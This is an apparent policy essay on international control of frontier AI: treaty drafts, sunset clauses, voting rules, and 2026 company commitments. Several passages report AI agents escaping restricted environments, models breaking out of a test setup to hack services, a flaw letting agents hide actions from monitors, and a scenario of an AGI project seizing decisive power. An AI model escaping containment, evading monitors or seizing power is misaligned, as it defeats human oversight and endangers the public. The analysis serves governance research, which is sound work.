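Rivals can also be much cheaper. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In another pair, the gap was smaller, at $15.17 and $6.12. These are advertised prices for running a model and don't show what it cost to train. But an AI project that relied on paying customers could lose them to cheaper rivals much faster than Intelsat did. A project that governments paid for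 directly, like the weather satellites, would be less exposed.

### What a ban on outside development changes

The lags above apply to rivals that are free to train new models. Intelsat never had full protection from rivals that were free to compete. Its 1964 agreements did not allow regional satellite systems, but the permanent agreements created a procedure for approving them. The rules never bound the Soviet Union or covered undersea cables.

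An effective ban on outside training would stop rivals from improving, so the official project's lead could grow from months to years. But the ban would have to cover the countries with the closest rivals. The nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty do not include China, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model in Raschka's comparison. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. A ban that bound only the founders would stop Amazon but not Kimi's developer, which was closer to the frontier.

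Restrictions short of a ban seem to slow rivals only modestly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting Chinese developers advanced chips in other Asian countries, and that American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The article forecasts that the Chinese lag will grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. That forecast relies heavily on press reports, and Raschka's later figure of about three months doesn't yet show the change, although he used a different measure.

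Enforcing a ban would also be harder in some respects than policing nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies physical things, and that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only the finished model is intangible, since developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Both points seem right, because inspectors could look for large data centres but would have little hope of finding every copy of a trained model.

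### Decisions, allies and armies

Slow decisions would do more damage to an AI project than they did to Inmarsat, whose members spent nine years agreeing on a new structure. If outsiders were free to compete and the project took even two years to approve an investment, open models could overtake its own long before the approval came. If a ban effectively kept outsiders from competing, slow decisions would still lose the members money and benefits, but they would not let anyone else take the lead.

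A dominant member might find it harder to act alone in AI, at least at first. The United States did not need its partners' technology when it allowed rivals to Intelsat, but in AI it depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. Forethought expects this dependence to give allies more bargaining power, but says the dependence could end if the United States built up its own industry or acquired enough chips. The allies could therefore lose their leverage just as the project was succeeding.

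Military demand could strengthen state control of frontier AI but weaken support for pooling control internationally. An army that relied on frontier AI would defend state control of it, much as the US armed forces have sustained GPS, but it would not want foreign governments to be able to switch off its systems. Armed forces avoided this problem with satellites by building separate networks alongside Intelsat. They would not have that option with AI if a treaty banned all frontier development outside a shared project.

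The loss of a founding motive would probably undermine AI controls about as quickly as it undermined earlier ones, because it depends much more on how governments see the world than on how fast the technology moves.

### Former owners with a claim

Governments created Intelsat, Inmarsat, Landsat and the American enrichment programme, so these had no previous owners to ask for them back. Frontier AI starts out privately owned, which makes wartime radio the closest precedent. The Navy returned the stations it had taken over but kept most of the coastal ones, which it had bought. This is only one case, but it suggests that a purchase is harder to undo than a temporary takeover, because a former owner who has been paid no longer has a claim to the property.

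Compensating the owners of AI companies is becoming more complicated. Zvi's *AI #195* notes Anthropic's stock market listing, after which any member of the public could become an owner. If a government took over the company without buying it, all of these shareholders would have a financial reason to keep demanding its return.

Political arguments for and against government control of AI are already being made. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants to take AI out of the hands of "oligarchs". R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control. Opinion articles do not show how many people agree with them, but these do show that free-market opposition exists before any handoff of AI to government control. The American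 challenge to Intelsat's monopoly, by contrast, came 20 years after Intelsat was founded.

The companies might also keep most of what they would need to resume developing AI on their own. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would hire existing companies to develop its models, so they could keep the staff and much of the know-how. When the government sold its rubber plants, the firms that already ran them had the same advantage over other buyers. Ending an AI handoff might take little more than cancelling a contract and lifting the ban on training outside the project.

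### What a government could take back

If a government sells its AI assets, it can later try to reverse the sale by buying them back, as France did with EDF. Data centres, chips and company shares have owners who can be paid or compelled to sell. The equipment might be out of date by then, and Landsat shows that replacing it can take years.

Nobody can buy back published weights, because no one owns or can locate all the copies. AISI explains that once weights are published, developers can never again monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. Controls on advanced chips would at best restrict the use of published models for a short time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

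In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The danger from a particular model may shrink as defenders repair the weaknesses it can exploit. AISI regards the lag between private and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A government that regained control could also prevent the release of more dangerous successors, but the models released before then would remain available.

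Theft has much the same effect as release, except that the thief may keep the copy private. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. This is only a suspicion, but a state could lose control of a model through theft without anyone deciding to sell or release it.

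Losing staff is harder to reverse than a sale but easier to reverse than a release. A government can hire new researchers, but it cannot take back the knowledge that the old ones have taken to another employer. It may also take longer to notice the loss, because the change would not appear in a treaty vote or share register. A public project could keep its data centres and legal powers while the people able to train new models left.

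### A few years or several decades

A handoff might have to last only five years if researchers quickly find adequate safeguards with the help of AI. All eight historical controls except the Navy's control of radio lasted longer than that. A handoff might instead have to last forty years, for example if the world is waiting for one of the slower solutions that MIRI proposed in 2024. Only three of the eight controls lasted that long (US enrichment, CoCom and Euratom), and Euratom's members left most of its powers unused.

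The historical record is fairly reassuring about a short handoff but worrying about a long one. The death rates of international organizations support this conclusion, because even a low rate per decade adds up over forty years.

These durations probably overstate how long the historical controls lasted in the respect most relevant to AI, because restrictions on outside development can end long before ownership does. Intelsat's members owned it for 37 years, but the original prohibition on regional systems lasted only nine. If safety depends on preventing outside development, the nine years are the better guide to how long similar controls on AI might last.

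It is also unclear whether a year of controlling AI is comparable to a year of controlling satellites. Five years is 15 times the recent four-month lag. If control fails because rivals catch up, an AI project could be tested as severely in five years as Intelsat was in several decades. If it fails because a new government has different priorities, calendar years are the right measure, because elections are no more frequent now.

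### The case against using these precedents

Critics could object that advanced AI matters too much for any of these comparisons to hold. Forethought put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion. AGI could be worth far more, and it could also transform intelligence work, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. Governments might fight over it in ways they never fought over telephone calls.

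In the Forethought study, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill conclude that these differences do not undermine Intelsat as a model. Larger benefits could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. American dependence on allies could make a shared project more attractive to everyone, though slower to negotiate. They accept that military secrets would make cooperation harder, and suggest giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and a wider group less. They also expect governments to become more involved in AI as its costs and military importance grow.

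This reply is reasonable on the question of whether governments could found such a project. It has much less bearing on whether the project would last, since the study hardly covers Intelsat's later years. A difference that helps to found the project can also harm it later. For example, if AI is worth enormous sums, members have more reason to join, but the strongest member has more to gain by taking everything for itself.

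A more fundamental objection is that an AI project, unlike any historical body, might be able to prevent anyone from ending it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe a scenario in which the governing board of the first AGI project decides whose instructions the system follows. The AGI then speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, which could automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a competitor. After that, the project would give power back only if it chose to. They call the details speculative, and the argument depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one place.

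They prefer that several democratic governments share control, partly because the leaders are unlikely to all want to make the project autocratic. If each of four leaders has an independent 20 percent chance of wanting this, the chance that all four do is only 0.16 percent (0.2⁴). But political crises often spread across borders, and a 2 percent chance of a shared crisis that turned all four governments authoritarian would be more than ten times as large. The calculation also assumes that no government could seize the project alone.

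MacAskill and Hadshar also recommend a temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's did. The precedent is weaker for AI because in 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for early control. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if it expected its lead in AI to grow. It would also have less reason to keep its promise when the term ended.

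No developer appears to have such a lead yet, since measured lags show that open models still catch up within months. A ban on outside development would remove that competition. This would protect a handoff from the pressure that helped undo Intelsat, but it would also make the project more likely to become too powerful for anyone to dismantle.

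## What AI proposals say about their own ending

If the members of an AI project kept the power to end it, its founding text would determine who could do so and how. Three proposals are detailed enough to compare on this point.

- *AGI project:* William MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published in January 2026, would create a jointly owned project to build AGI.
- *Superintelligence ban:* *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is MIRI's draft. In May 2026 MIRI was still promoting it, in MIRI's *Summary* (2026).
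- *MAGIC:* Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else.

| | AGI project | Superintelligence ban | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045 | Unlimited | No clause |
| Changing the terms | Two-thirds of the votes | Consensus of a council, at first the United States and China | No clause, though MAGIC would lower its limit on computing power over time |
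| Withdrawal | No clause | 12 months' notice, with large chip clusters removed or disabled | No clause |
| Release to companies | Two-thirds of the votes | Companies may keep their chips in monitored sites | No clause |
| What remains afterwards | No clause | Members may still act against a former member that pursues superintelligence | No clause |

Hausenloy and colleagues left political feasibility and legislation aside, which helps explain the gaps in the last column. They proposed that MAGIC's scientists sign non-compete clauses so that they could not join similar projects after leaving, but included no equivalent for countries. A country that left would presumably face the export controls on AI chips that the paper recommends for non-members.

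### When the interim treaty would end

MacAskill's draft gives the members five years from the arrival of AGI to agree on definitive arrangements, with a final deadline of 2045. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years. If it had not arrived by 2045, they would have to agree before the technology existed, which might be easier because nobody would yet know who stood to gain.

The deadline therefore depends on who decides that AGI exists. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had met this definition, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. Members that liked the interim terms would want it to decide late, while those that expected better terms to follow would want it to decide early.

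MacAskill's draft, like Euratom's supply chapter, has no rule for a missed deadline. Amending the treaty requires two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 percent, so it could block any definitive arrangement it disliked. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its advantage, but if they lapsed, so would the ban on training frontier models outside the project.

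### Who could vote to release AGI to companies

The project would own the models and other intellectual property that its contractors developed. Its members could vote to "pass intellectual property rights (and the ability to commercialise) to a private company", the equivalent of a privatization. The draft lists this among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes.

Voting power is based on equity. The United States gets 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Later buyers can purchase the remaining 23 percent in stages. They may include companies and individuals, but their shares carry no vote.

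If all shares count towards the total, two-thirds is 66.7 points. The United States would need another 14.7, and the other founders together have 15. If those eight founders held equal shares, each would have about 1.9 points, so the United States would need all eight or help from other countries.

But the draft does not specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. The answer could decide whether the United States needs any partners:

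| Shares that count towards the total | US share of the vote | Further points the US needs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 14.7 |
| 88.5 (companies hold half of the 23, which do not count) | 58.8% | 7 |
| 77 (companies hold all of the 23, which do not count) | 67.5% | None |
| 67 (only the founders' shares count) | 77.6% | None |

The United States could decide alone once 22 points of equity dropped out of the total, because its 52 points would be two-thirds of the remaining 78. The last row might describe the project's early years, before anyone had bought the later shares. It is calculated as if countries that receive the reserved 10 percent without joining would have no vote, which is also unclear in the draft.

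In the main text of his proposal, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree. Six of the nine would have to support a release, so the United States would need five partners however the shares were counted. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, which might allow the United States to privatize AGI alone. The omission may well be an oversight, as MacAskill describes the document as work in progress.

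On any of these counts, the United States could also block a major decision. Enforcing the project's rules is a major decision, and the draft does not bar a member from voting in its own case. The United States could therefore stop the others from acting against an American company that broke the training ban. Formally lifting the ban would take two-thirds of the votes, but a single large member could let it fall into disuse by blocking enforcement.

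The draft also has no withdrawal clause, but members might still be able to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave such a treaty if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Members could disagree about whether either condition was met.

### MIRI's unlimited agreement

Article XV of MIRI's draft begins, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." MIRI thinks a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that an open-ended agreement lets leaders choose later. It acknowledges that unlimited treaties do end. In 1994, a new agreement replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, keeping its rules and creating the World Trade Organization. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

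The articles contain no test for when the danger is over. In the accompanying paper, MIRI's team suggests some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong research field with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend)
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
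- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

These conditions have no thresholds, so in practice the Executive Council would have to judge whether the world had met them. The council at first consists of the United States and China and can amend the agreement by consensus, so the two governments could lift the ban for everyone, and either could block its removal. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would not need their approval.

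A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, the same test as in START. During the 12-month notice period, it must remove from its territory, or make permanently unusable, advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. By the paper's estimates, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. In a year they could do about 3,000 times as much computation, so a state that left with its chips could become dangerous quickly.

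MIRI says it could not readily find a precedent for such strict exit terms. A state determined to leave might ignore them, as North Korea ignored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions despite later sanctions. MIRI would therefore keep former members subject to "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. Members promise not to treat such actions as provocations, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by that promise. MIRI also mentions stronger options it did not adopt, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

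MIRI has changed the treaty's institutions more than its exit terms. The earlier version, *Article XV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also had unlimited duration and a 12-month notice period, but a departing state notified a central international agency. The newer draft gives more of the verification work to the United States and China themselves.

### Conditions and targets instead of dates

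Other proposals would relax control when a condition is met. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, would let innovation go ahead "once world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it would be safe and beneficial. The passage gives no deadline for that judgement.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests letting a company develop a more general AI system if it shows a regulator that the risk of losing control of the system is below, say, 0.002 percent a year. The proposal describes this as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. Even if a regulator could measure such a small risk, a limit for each model would not limit the total risk. If 100 models each just met the standard and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.2 percent a year and nearly 8 percent over 40 years.

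The opening phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, consists of measures that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence "for the next 20 years". This is how long the measures are meant to work, not an expiry date. The next phase would build an international oversight system "that does not collapse over time", so the plan intends this system to last longer than the initial period of safety.

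### Leaving AI companies in private hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model avoids a public handoff. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. It would still regulate them, and could stop them from developing more advanced models until they met safety standards.

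Bostrom argues that long-established property rights may prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. Under his model, governments have no ownership to give up, so the main risks are that they break their promise not to take over the companies or lose the will to regulate them. A later government could break that promise by changing the law, though foreign investors and data centres spread across several countries would make this harder. The same protections would be a disadvantage if a government had a good reason to take control in an emergency.

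### Should an AI treaty have a sunset clause?

Supporters of an end date worry most that a project will become permanent because nobody can agree to close it. Under a sunset clause, the project's authority ends unless its members renew it. Opponents can reply that a project powerful enough to dominate the world could ignore the date. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's timetable, because members might not renegotiate until five years after AGI, when the project could already have superintelligence. Officials, soldiers and staff would still know when the project's orders had lost their legal basis, but the end date would be more useful if it came before the project was that powerful.

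A temporary treaty may also be easier to sign. That has some value if the alternative is no treaty while the danger is growing, even though opponents can cite Fearon's model to argue that it only postpones the hard bargaining. The members may know more by the time they have to bargain again.

The two sides also disagree about how to correct mistakes. Opponents of expiry point out that members can amend a treaty without ending it. In an emergency, MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change some limits immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. Supporters answer that a member that benefits from a mistake can veto an amendment, but would need the others' consent to keep that benefit if the treaty were about to expire.

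The strongest objection to a sunset clause is that it gives everyone a date to wait for. Companies and governments could collect chips, keep their research teams together and start training the day after the treaty expired. Supporters of a sunset clause can reply that a treaty with no end date but a withdrawal clause lets any member choose its own date. This reply is fair when withdrawal is easy, but less so for MIRI's treaty, which requires a departing state to give up its chips.

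An end date also weakens the treaty's hold on a member that expects to grow stronger, because that member can accept the current terms, wait, and then refuse to renew without better ones. But without an end date, that member might refuse to join, or might leave an unlimited treaty as the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The best choice therefore depends on whether the member would accept a permanent treaty with heavy penalties for leaving, and a government confident of future strength probably would not.

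Much of this dispute depends on what happens if the members fail to agree in time. If the ban on outside training expires along with the project, the strongest member gains from delay. If everything continues, members who like the interim terms gain from delay. Under a third option, the ban would continue but the project would lose its permission to train more advanced models. All the members would then lose something until they agreed, and none could lawfully get ahead by waiting. This rule would be risky if countries outside the treaty were close behind, because they could catch up while the project was barred from advancing. Neither MacAskill's draft nor MIRI's includes this rule.

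### What tools from the historical cases could add

Under MacAskill's draft, if the project's members transferred its intellectual property to a company, no remaining body would have a specific duty to supervise that company. The members could create one before the transfer, as Inmarsat's members did, and give it an income that the company could not withhold.

Only Executive Council members would fund the technical body in MIRI's proposal, and they must adopt its budget by consensus, so either the United States or China could leave it without money. Either could also veto a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The agreement has unlimited duration, but it could therefore fall into disuse without anyone giving notice of withdrawal. As a partial safeguard, the two countries would also run their own verification, using all the information the technical body collects.

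IMSO's special share let it veto certain changes to Inmarsat's constitution after the sale. In MacAskill's project, the founders' kill switches and divided model weights could give them more power over a private owner than IMSO had, but the draft does not specify whether they would keep either after a transfer. Even if they did, the company might train a new model on other computers and hold all of its weights, so a veto over the company's safety rules would need to cover future models too.

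Governments could also keep a legal power to refuse training runs, much as Euratom kept its power to refuse fuel contracts. Under MacAskill's draft, members would need the project's approval for any run above 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's draft would require approval above 10²² and ban runs above 10²⁴. Its members would also update a register of their large chip clusters at least every 90 days, which would help them resume enforcement after a lapse.

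Unlike Euratom's power, a fixed limit on computing would weaken with age. MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could reach a capability that now takes 10²⁷ operations with about 4 × 10²⁴, far below the level at which MacAskill's project would have to approve the run. Officials would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, even in years when they did not want to refuse anyone. All three proposals in the first table allow for changing the limit, and MIRI's would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

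## Would AI controls be dismantled once the danger seemed past?

An official who has lowered a computing limit every year for a decade, and never had to refuse a training run, will eventually have to explain why the limit should stay. The argument that governments would dismantle AI controls too early starts from this situation:

1. Effective controls prevent serious incidents.
2. After some quiet years, people take the lack of incidents as a sign that the technology is safe.
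3. The costs of control, such as delayed products and inspectors' salaries, stay as visible as before.
4. Support falls, and governments lift the controls while the danger may remain.

Few people conclude from the rarity of collisions that air traffic control should be abolished, probably because they can see why crowded skies need it. It is more plausible that people would reason this way about AI, because the public cannot easily see what the controls prevent.

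### What ten quiet years show

Suppose there is an even chance that the danger persists. If it does and the controls work, there is a 2 percent chance each year of an incident the public would notice. If the danger has passed, there are no such incidents. Ten quiet years then have a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, if the danger persists, and of 1 if it has passed. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence, so the probability that the danger persists becomes:

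(0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.45

A second observer ignores the controls and assumes that a dangerous technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a visible incident each year. The probability of ten years without one would then be 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and this observer concludes that there is about a 10 percent chance that the technology is still dangerous.

| Quiet years | Chance that danger persists, allowing for controls | The same, ignoring controls |
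|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 40% | 1% |
| 40 | 31% | About 0.01% |

The 20 percent figure may be a good estimate of the risk without controls, but the second observer wrongly applies it to years when the controls were working. If governments lifted the controls after ten quiet years, the chance of an incident in the next year would be about 9 percent (0.45 × 20 percent), while the second observer would expect about 2 percent.

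The example assumes that the controls work, but people often disagree about that. If the first observer thought there was an even chance that they worked, ten quiet years would lower the probability of danger to about 32 percent. Someone who thinks the controls are useless can reasonably arrive at 10 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on the record of incidents and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about how well the controls worked.

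### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Testing safeguards can produce evidence that a period without accidents would not. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors.

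Records of near misses, meaning harmful attempts that the controls stopped, help show whether the danger has passed because near misses should be more common than incidents. If a continuing danger had a 30 percent chance of producing a near miss each year, ten years without one would lower the probability that the danger remained from 50 percent to about 3 percent. This inference holds only if near misses are detected and reported. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If a system had that flaw, the absence of recorded near misses would be only weak evidence that the danger had passed.

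People can also misread near misses. The risk researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people often treated a near miss as a success and then took greater risks.

Governments could also relax the controls in stages and watch what happens. Suppose they lift some controls after the ten quiet years, and this raises the yearly chance of an incident, if the danger persists, from 2 to 8 percent. Five more quiet years would then lower the probability that the danger persists from 45 to 35 percent, a larger drop than another ten quiet years under full controls would bring. There would also be about a 15 percent chance of an incident during those five years. That risk might be acceptable if the incident were small and governments could restore the controls afterwards, but not if it could be an irreversible catastrophe.

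### Panic and neglect in pandemic preparedness

Public health offers an example of fading attention. In 2016, Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca described a "fear-apathy cycle." *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, summarizes their view that governments panic during an outbreak, sometimes adopting draconian and undemocratic measures, and then do nothing for long periods. The cycle can therefore involve too much control as well as too little.

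Funding has roughly followed this pattern. Donors spent more on preparedness after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa but did not sustain the increase in 2017, according to a comparison of spending in 2013, 2015 and 2017 described in Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus*. *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* warned in 2017 that the world was "once again, in a phase of neglect". According to Barnsley's *R&D funding for infectious diseases needs to become less reactive*, funding for coronavirus research fell in 2018, the year before COVID-19 appeared, as memories of the SARS and MERS outbreaks faded.

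Development aid for pandemic preparedness was small even with the peaks included. Think Global Health's *Avoiding health spending panic and neglect* puts it at $6.5 billion between 1990 and 2021, or about $200 million a year, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

These figures support only part of the dismantling argument. Donors lost interest after Ebola had visibly killed thousands of people, not because they mistook successful prevention for safety. Ending a legal ban also requires somebody to repeal it, whereas aid budgets shrink if nobody renews them.

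Some institutions have resisted the cycle. Barnsley points to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017, which pools money from public and philanthropic investors and commits it in advance. In 2018 it drove a 30 percent increase in funding for Lassa fever, while funding for other lesser-known priority diseases fell. In *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, Sharma and colleagues recommend a standing mechanism to finance rapid responses. An AI treaty body with several years of guaranteed income would also be less exposed to a loss of interest.

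### How AI commitments changed in 2026

AI companies and regulators have already loosened some commitments and tightened others.

| Change in 2026 | Direction | Main stated reason | Did anyone claim lower danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Looser | Competition, and flaws in the old policy | No |
| EU postpones duties for high-risk AI, July | Looser | Standards not ready, cost of compliance | No |
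| OpenAI resumes frontier training, October | End of a temporary pause | Repaired safeguards | Yes, because of the repairs |
| Anthropic holds back new models, November | Tighter | More time for safety work | No |

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed this promise, on the grounds that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do. In a statement quoted by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

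Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives more weight to design flaws and cost. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that he does not think current systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, but that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of far more dangerous capabilities within two years. He thought Anthropic could meet the old policy's security standards for such models only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its business almost as severely.

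Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe but Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the earlier policy had an escape clause, so the pause was never unconditional. They came to prefer an honest statement of the limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers nevertheless think that Anthropic broke its commitments. The change log of the policy's later version lists four more revisions between April and July, making nine versions in under three years.

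OpenAI's pauses followed visible incidents. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the "great cost and delays" of meeting its new security standards. After an incident in September, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1.

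OpenAI justified the October restart by saying it had tested and repaired its defences, which amounts to saying that the danger had fallen. But this was OpenAI's own judgement, and METR and Redwood had not verified its repairs of the weaknesses they had reported. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they also said such decisions were difficult when a company did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

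The European Union's amendments to its AI Act took effect on July 27. They postponed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the cost of compliance. The amendments also tightened the law by adding a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery.

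On November 30, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to slow down. It paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. No incident prompted the six-week delay, and the company will extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such delays costly, but the share price rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

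No company or regulator in this record loosened a control because quiet years had made AI look safe. There had been no quiet years, so the record cannot show whether they would lead people to dismantle controls. It does show that competition and cost can weaken a commitment while the danger is still growing, and that incidents can quickly bring restrictions back.

These are company and regulatory commitments, so they are weak evidence about treaty bodies. Anthropic can change its policy with its own board's approval, but amending a treaty usually requires the consent of other governments. A treaty might also bind the rivals whose behavior Anthropic cited. If it did, competition would be a weaker reason to loosen the controls, but cost and a false sense of safety could still undermine them.

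### Control that outlasts the danger

Governments could also keep controls after the danger had passed. Officials would have jobs and powers to defend, as the theory of the ratchet predicts, and they might hold most of the evidence about whether the controls were still necessary. They could truthfully say that quiet years are weak evidence that the danger has passed. In the example above, an observer who allowed for the effect of the controls would need about 109 quiet years before the probability of danger fell from 50 to 10 percent, so a government that relied on incident records alone would have an excuse to keep control for generations.

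The benefits lost to AI controls could be very large. Altman and Brockman say AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping in the search for medical treatments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly because of such benefits, although he wants the law to limit its speed. The largest loss from control may be as hard to see as a prevented catastrophe, because patients cannot miss a treatment that nobody has invented. That would weaken the argument that controls will be dismantled, which assumes that people notice the drawbacks of control more readily than the harm it prevents.

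Concentrated power is harder to reverse. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody uses the controlling body to seize power, and that this would be as bad as the incident the controls prevent. Over 40 years, that adds up to about a 33 percent chance. If the danger from AI persists, lifting the controls raises the yearly chance of an incident by 18 percentage points, from 2 to 20 percent. Keeping the controls is therefore safer only if the probability that the danger persists is above 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. Counting the benefits lost because of the controls would justify lifting them sooner.

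If quiet years were the only evidence, the probability would take about 140 years to fall that low, and by then there would be about a 75 percent chance that somebody had seized power. Better evidence about the danger is therefore just as valuable to people who fear those running the controls as it is to people who fear the technology.

### Rules for deciding when to end control

Every rule for ending control risks ending it too early or keeping it too long.

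| Rule | Control ends too early if | Control lasts too long if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The danger outlasts the date | The danger passes years before the date |
| Safety tests | The tests miss a danger, or the examiners want a pass | Nobody can meet the standard |
| Supermajority to end control | Most members make the same mistake | A minority benefits from keeping it |
| Staged release | An early stage is irreversible, or the danger appears only at full scale | Officials keep adding stages |

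A fixed end date, as set by the sunset clauses in some treaty drafts, is the only one of these rules that requires no judgement about the danger. It is therefore useful against officials who would never admit that their work was finished, but it is also the rule most likely to end control at a dangerous time.

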